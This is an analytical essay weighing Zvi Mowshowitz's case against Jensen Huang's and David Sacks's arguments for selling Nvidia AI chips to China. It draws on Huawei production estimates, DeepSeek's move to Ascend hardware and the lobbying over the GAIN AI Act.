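Mowshowitz treated the approval of the H200 in December 2025 as a serious defeat. His post called selling it "way, way" less bad than selling the B30A would have been, and "way, way" worse than selling the H20. The ranking follows from IFP's figures. The H200 has about six times the H20's processing power, but training with it would cost a Chinese lab about 50 percent extra, compared with 20 percent for the B30A. For inference, the lab would pay two to six times as much as an American lab with Blackwell chips. H200s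 would therefore help China train leading models, but serving those models to many users would still be expensive.

The H200 was an older chip, but IFP's Tim Fist pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips from its generation. Shortly before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department unsealed a guilty plea in a smuggling case involving the H100 and H200, which it described as "among the most advanced GPUs ever developed".

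Mowshowitz could think of only two ways the decision might not be terrible. China might refuse the chips, and the approval would do little harm or good. Or the chips might contain some secret remote control, though he said he had no reason to believe they did. He thought the government's 25 percent was better than nothing, mostly because it would probably reduce sales, but called it "chump change" next to the strategic value of the chips. If it was too late to stop the sales, he wanted strict limits on quantity and no similar approvals for newer chips.

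This time he was more careful in his predictions. Nvidia's shares rose only about 1.3 percent on the news and soon lost half of that. He listed possible reasons, including that America would reverse the decision, that China would refuse the chips, that Congress or strict limits would keep sales small, and that investors had expected the approval all along. He took the weak reaction as a sign that the sales "might not scale".

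That was a good reading. He had quoted a CNBC estimate of $3.5 billion in quarterly revenue, which he said would be a disaster for national security. With Beijing holding back most imports, sales came to only $2.4 billion in the last full quarter before Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping. Mowshowitz was right that Chinese companies wanted the chips, but he was wrong about the H20, and probably the B30A, in expecting their government to let them buy freely.

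## How does he answer the case for selling?

Huang gave his fullest defence of selling chips to China in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Patel. Patel played devil's advocate and pressed him on the subject for nearly 40 minutes. Mowshowitz answered Huang almost line by line in his commentary. He had already rejected many of the same arguments in December 2025, when David Sacks made them.

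### The case at its strongest

Huang's main argument is that if Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia chips, they will write software for Huawei's instead. He said half the world's AI developers are in China. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, its programming platform, and moving to another platform takes time and money. Huang compared CUDA's hold on developers to that of x86 and Arm, the processor designs in most computers and phones. Chinese companies give many of their models away, so buyers in India, Africa and the Middle East could end up with models that run best on Chinese hardware. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

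Sacks takes this tech stack argument further. He argues that an American stack, such as Nvidia chips running OpenAI's models, competes with a Chinese one, such as Huawei chips running DeepSeek's, so selling the chips should help American models too.

In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that sales to China take revenue from Chinese chipmakers and pay for research on Nvidia's next chips. It says a ban gives Huawei its home market without American competition. ITIF supported selling the H200 for these reasons, but opposed the government's 25 percent charge because it would leave Nvidia less to reinvest.

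Huang also objected to voluntarily giving up the world's second-largest computing market. "If we lose it, we lose it," he told Patel. "But why do we concede it?" He wanted American companies to get the newest chips first and Nvidia to compete everywhere else.

### Do sales tie China to American technology?

Mowshowitz calls the tech stack "a mirage". His example is Anthropic, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. He says engineers can move most models to any sufficiently capable chip and lose only a little efficiency. He expects moving them to get easier as AI does more of the work.

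Anthropic's example shows that a company can use several kinds of chip, but it is weaker evidence that switching is easy. Huang replied that "a lot of work" goes into it. Mowshowitz writes that Google and Amazon invested early and got Anthropic "locked into" their chips, so Nvidia came too late. DeepSeek's reported trouble training on Huawei chips also suggests that switching can be hard.

DeepSeek has since provided a better test. On 1 December 2026 it described how it serves its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and released the code. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said these chips were already handling substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, each stream of output ran at about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis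 predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

Huang was therefore right that DeepSeek would move towards Huawei. But the code DeepSeek released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a customer abroad doesn't need Huawei hardware to run the model well. This is evidence for Mowshowitz's view that models are portable. The controls probably contributed to the move, since Shan and Patel say DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. They also mention pressure within China to build a fully domestic system, and American sales would not remove that pressure.

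Mowshowitz's better reply is that Chinese customers would use Nvidia's chips to run Chinese models. They are "not going to use them to run ChatGPT or Claude", he wrote in his H200 post. This is a strong answer to Sacks, whose argument depends on chip sales helping American models, but a weaker one to Huang, who wants America to win in chips for its own sake. Huang describes the AI industry as a five-layer cake, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top, and says America should lead in every layer.

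Mowshowitz replies that Nvidia's share of the profits from AI will eventually be tiny compared with that of models and applications. Nvidia's profits don't yet support this forecast. *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (Smith, 2026) puts them at up to $120 billion a year and growing fast.

Mowshowitz takes the tech stack argument a little more seriously for countries such as Saudi Arabia, where an American company can sell a complete data centre. But he points out that every chip China imports lets it export another. Leicht considers this a strong objection to H20 sales on the administration's own terms, because China is unlikely to export many Huawei chips while it is short of them at home.

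Sacks had warned of foreign Huawei data centres, and in April 2026 Mowshowitz asked where they all were. Huawei has since made at least a start. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing overseas.

### Would sales slow Huawei down?

Mowshowitz argues that Huawei, like Nvidia, can sell every chip it makes, so Nvidia's sales in China don't take customers from Huawei. He expects Beijing to block Nvidia's sales if they ever threaten Huawei. He also thinks the sales could speed up Chinese chipmaking, because better AI would help Chinese engineers design chips.

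Beijing's restrictions on the H20 and the H200 support Mowshowitz's argument. China's refusal of the H20 is a reason to doubt that America can keep China dependent by offering it more chips. This interpretation is at least as good as ITIF's, which is that the refusal proves the American ban had given China what it wanted.

Still, American policy has probably made Beijing more determined to become self-sufficient. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, found authoritative commentators who warned against depending on Nvidia again. Their best example was Washington's sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025. Huang has a point that the controls encouraged self-sufficiency, but renewed sales may not reverse that, because America could cut them off again.

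Mowshowitz argues that selling chips to China won't pay for extra research as long as chips stay scarce. Nvidia already sells all it can make, so a sale to China replaces a sale to someone else.

### How much can Huawei make?

Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips. The second figure is a poor measure of AI chip production because, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains, it includes the chips in washing machines and car engines. The article estimated China's output of chips that matter for AI at roughly a million, of which between 300,000 and 600,000 would be Huawei's flagship Ascend 910C. That chip is slightly worse than Nvidia's H20 for training.

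In December 2025, Mowshowitz relied on an IFP analysis that put China's production at 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. In April he relayed Peter Wildeford's statement that Huawei could meet 1 to 4 percent of *Chinese* demand. That is a different measure, and it may be a garbled version of IFP's 2025 figure.

Other estimates support the comparison with America. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, McGuire put its total computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027. A more recent study from the research group Epoch AI, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. IFP and McGuire favour strict controls, but Epoch's figure is close to theirs.

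SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a much more optimistic estimate of what China's factories could make. It calculated that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, but a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has little of.

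Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, its compute output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Huang answers that China can link more of its weaker chips together, because it has plenty of electricity. He is partly right. ITIF notes that Huawei sells a system of 384 Ascend chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that people should judge Chinese compute by such systems rather than by single chips. But Huawei's design needs five times as many chips, so it doesn't help much with a chip shortage.

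Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of Huang's argument. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate its size. It is one of China's largest by AI computing capacity, but has only about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. One site can't show how much compute a whole country has, but Huawei is this far behind even though it has the energy and first claim on its own chips.

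### Does Huang contradict himself?

Mowshowitz complains that Huang "tries to have many things both ways". In the clearest case, Huang claimed that China already has plenty of compute, then a few minutes later praised Chinese researchers for the clever algorithms they write "because they're limited in compute". Smith, an economics blogger, noticed this too, and asked why anyone would pay so much for Nvidia's chips if older ones wired together would do the same job.

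Huang also said China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered". China could fill them if it had enough chips. Patel concluded that every chip America sells would add to China's compute, since China has the electricity to run it.

Other contradictions depend on how Mowshowitz reads Huang. He says Huang claims that Nvidia's sales would make no difference to China's compute. Huang did suggest that Huawei would fill the gap, but he later told Patel, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" Huang seems to think that keeping developers on CUDA is worth giving China the extra compute. It is also consistent to say that Nvidia's chips are better and that Chinese companies will buy Huawei's when they have no choice.

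Mowshowitz is least fair to Huang in interpreting his comment that it was good news when a company develops a model that runs best on American technology. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Huang would be happy for China to develop the best model in the world, provided it ran on Nvidia's hardware. But Patel asked Huang about almost exactly that case, in which a Chinese company used Nvidia chips to reach Mythos's hacking abilities first. Huang answered, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." Mowshowitz doesn't quote this answer. A better criticism is that Huang didn't explain how he would prevent it while selling the chips.

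Huang claims both that America has a hundredfold lead in compute and that China has enough to train a model like Mythos. These claims are consistent if a dangerous model needs a fixed amount of compute and China already has that much. Patel replied that there is no such threshold, because more compute always allows better models and more copies of them.

### Nvidia's lobbying and the GAIN AI Act

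Mowshowitz proposed that Nvidia meet Western demand first, and he wrote that Huang "strongly opposes" such compromises. The record supports this claim, because Congress had considered a similar rule the year before.

The GAIN AI Act, led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them abroad. Fedasiuk (2025), a supporter of the act, says in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* that it was aimed at China and 24 other countries and would not have deprived allies of chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill.

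The news report *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* described Nvidia's "unconventional lobbying blitz" against the GAIN AI Act, which presented the bill as the work of "A.I. doomers", to the surprise of its Republican backers. According to the same report, Nvidia could make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. Nvidia also distinguished between its chips for China and those for America. A critic quoted in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* replied that both use the same components and come from the same factories.

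Sacks also lobbied against the Act, urging Senate Republicans in September 2025 to drop it, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. His stated reason was that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips.

Some independent analysts agreed that the Act was a bad idea. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the Act would force American chipmakers to disclose pending deals, and that foreign rivals could use the information to win customers.

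Congress dropped the provision in December 2025. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), an opinion column, attributed this to the industry's lobbying. The White House's opposition may have mattered as much. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* had already noted that the House's version of the defence bill contained nothing similar. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang called it "wise" of lawmakers to back away.

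Mowshowitz accused Sacks of having "repeatedly put private industry interests, especially those of Nvidia, above the interests of America". Sacks did take Nvidia's side on the Act and on exports, but that doesn't establish his motive. Leicht warned against assuming that Nvidia had captured the administration, since officials could have a strategic reason for wanting the sales.

Mowshowitz wrote that Huang cares only about Nvidia's sales and "keeps trying to mislead us to get permission". He believes Huang sincerely doesn't expect superintelligence but is only pretending not to see why the tech stack argument fails. His only evidence that Huang is pretending is the weakness of Huang's answers. He said he didn't much blame a chief executive for wanting to sell to anyone, and thought the harshest reactions to the interview went slightly too far.

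Mowshowitz wrote at the start of his commentary that he is "a direct shareholder of Nvidia," without saying how much stock he owns. If selling to China would raise Nvidia's profits, he is arguing against his own financial interest. But he thinks Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere, so he may not expect the controls to cost him anything.

### Does it all depend on when superintelligence arrives?

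Sriram Krishnan, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, thought he could predict anyone's reaction to the interview from their expectations about AI. He thought people who expect the leading companies to build AI at least as capable as humans within a few years would side with Patel, and everyone else would probably side with Huang.

Mowshowitz agreed that this matters a great deal. He thinks Huang's case is hopeless for anyone who finds such AI plausible within about ten years. He says people who don't expect it should also reject the case, because compute already matters for the economy and national security. He wrote that Huang's arguments would be strong only for someone who thinks it hardly matters who has the compute or whose models people use, and that such a person should be betting against Nvidia's shares.

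Smith's reaction supports Mowshowitz on this point. Smith judged the debate mainly on military advantage and warned his readers that Mowshowitz is "very focused on the concept of superintelligence", but he still called Mowshowitz's analysis very good and found Huang's argument about compute incoherent. He thought Huang had some interesting points but articulated them badly. He also thought Huang had ignored the success of the separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

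Those equipment controls are why Huawei can't simply make more and better chips. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* judged that Patel won on substance, but suggested the fight over chip exports might be a distraction while Washington left loopholes in the equipment rules.

Dean Ball regretted that Huang had argued so badly. Ball complained of a "monoculture" in which young AI policy researchers can hardly be taken seriously unless they support export controls. Mowshowitz replied that a debate ought to look one-sided when one side simply wants to make money at everyone else's expense. He added that he would want to hear good arguments against the controls if they existed, but he hadn't heard any.

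Leicht had already published a better argument than Huang's. He argued that H20 sales might delay Chinese companies from designing their models and chips closely together, because Nvidia's chips would remain the easier choice for a few years. He didn't claim that the sales would make China loyal to Nvidia or stop it from building factories. He doubted that the extra computing China got in the meantime was worth much, so the delay might justify the sales. Leicht was reconstructing the case for the sales and remained unsure whether to support them.

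Mowshowitz does not seem to have answered Leicht directly. He usually replies that sales create no lasting dependence and don't slow China's factories, and Leicht largely accepts both points. DeepSeek's work with Huawei in 2026 is the kind of close integration Leicht hoped to postpone. But Leicht's plan required Beijing to let companies keep buying American chips, and he thought a firm American commitment to the sales might "perhaps" persuade it. Washington then offered the much stronger H200, and Beijing held back most of those as well.
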